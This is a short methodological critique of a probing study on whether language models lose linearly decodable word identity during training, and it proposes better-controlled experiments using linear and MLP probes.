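If the injectivity theorem applies to these models, erasure is the least likely explanation. Exact reconstruction has also worked on similar models. The evidence supports only the claim that word identity became harder to decode with a ridge probe trained on a few examples per word. It doesn't establish that the new encoding is nonlinear.

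It also doesn't show whether the models still use word identity. The researchers ran their steering experiments on inflection, and they measured success by whether their own linear probe changed its prediction. Adding the difference between two classes' average activations will often change a linear probe's prediction, regardless of what the model does with the activations afterwards.

A better experiment would use a few hundred common lexemes with hundreds of occurrences each. At an early and a late checkpoint, researchers would train a softmax linear probe and a wide MLP with a direct linear path from input to output, so that the MLP could always match the linear probe. They would plot both scores against the number of examples per lexeme.

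If the linear probe regains its earlier accuracy at the later checkpoint, the decline occurred because the probe needed more examples or because it used ridge regression. If only the MLP does, the encoding has become nonlinear, provided that the MLP doesn't do equally well on words with random labels. Training on "walk" and "walks" and scoring on "walked" could test whether the probes detect lexemes rather than memorised forms. If every probe fails, replacing the word with others while keeping the preceding text fixed could show whether the activations at the word's last token change.
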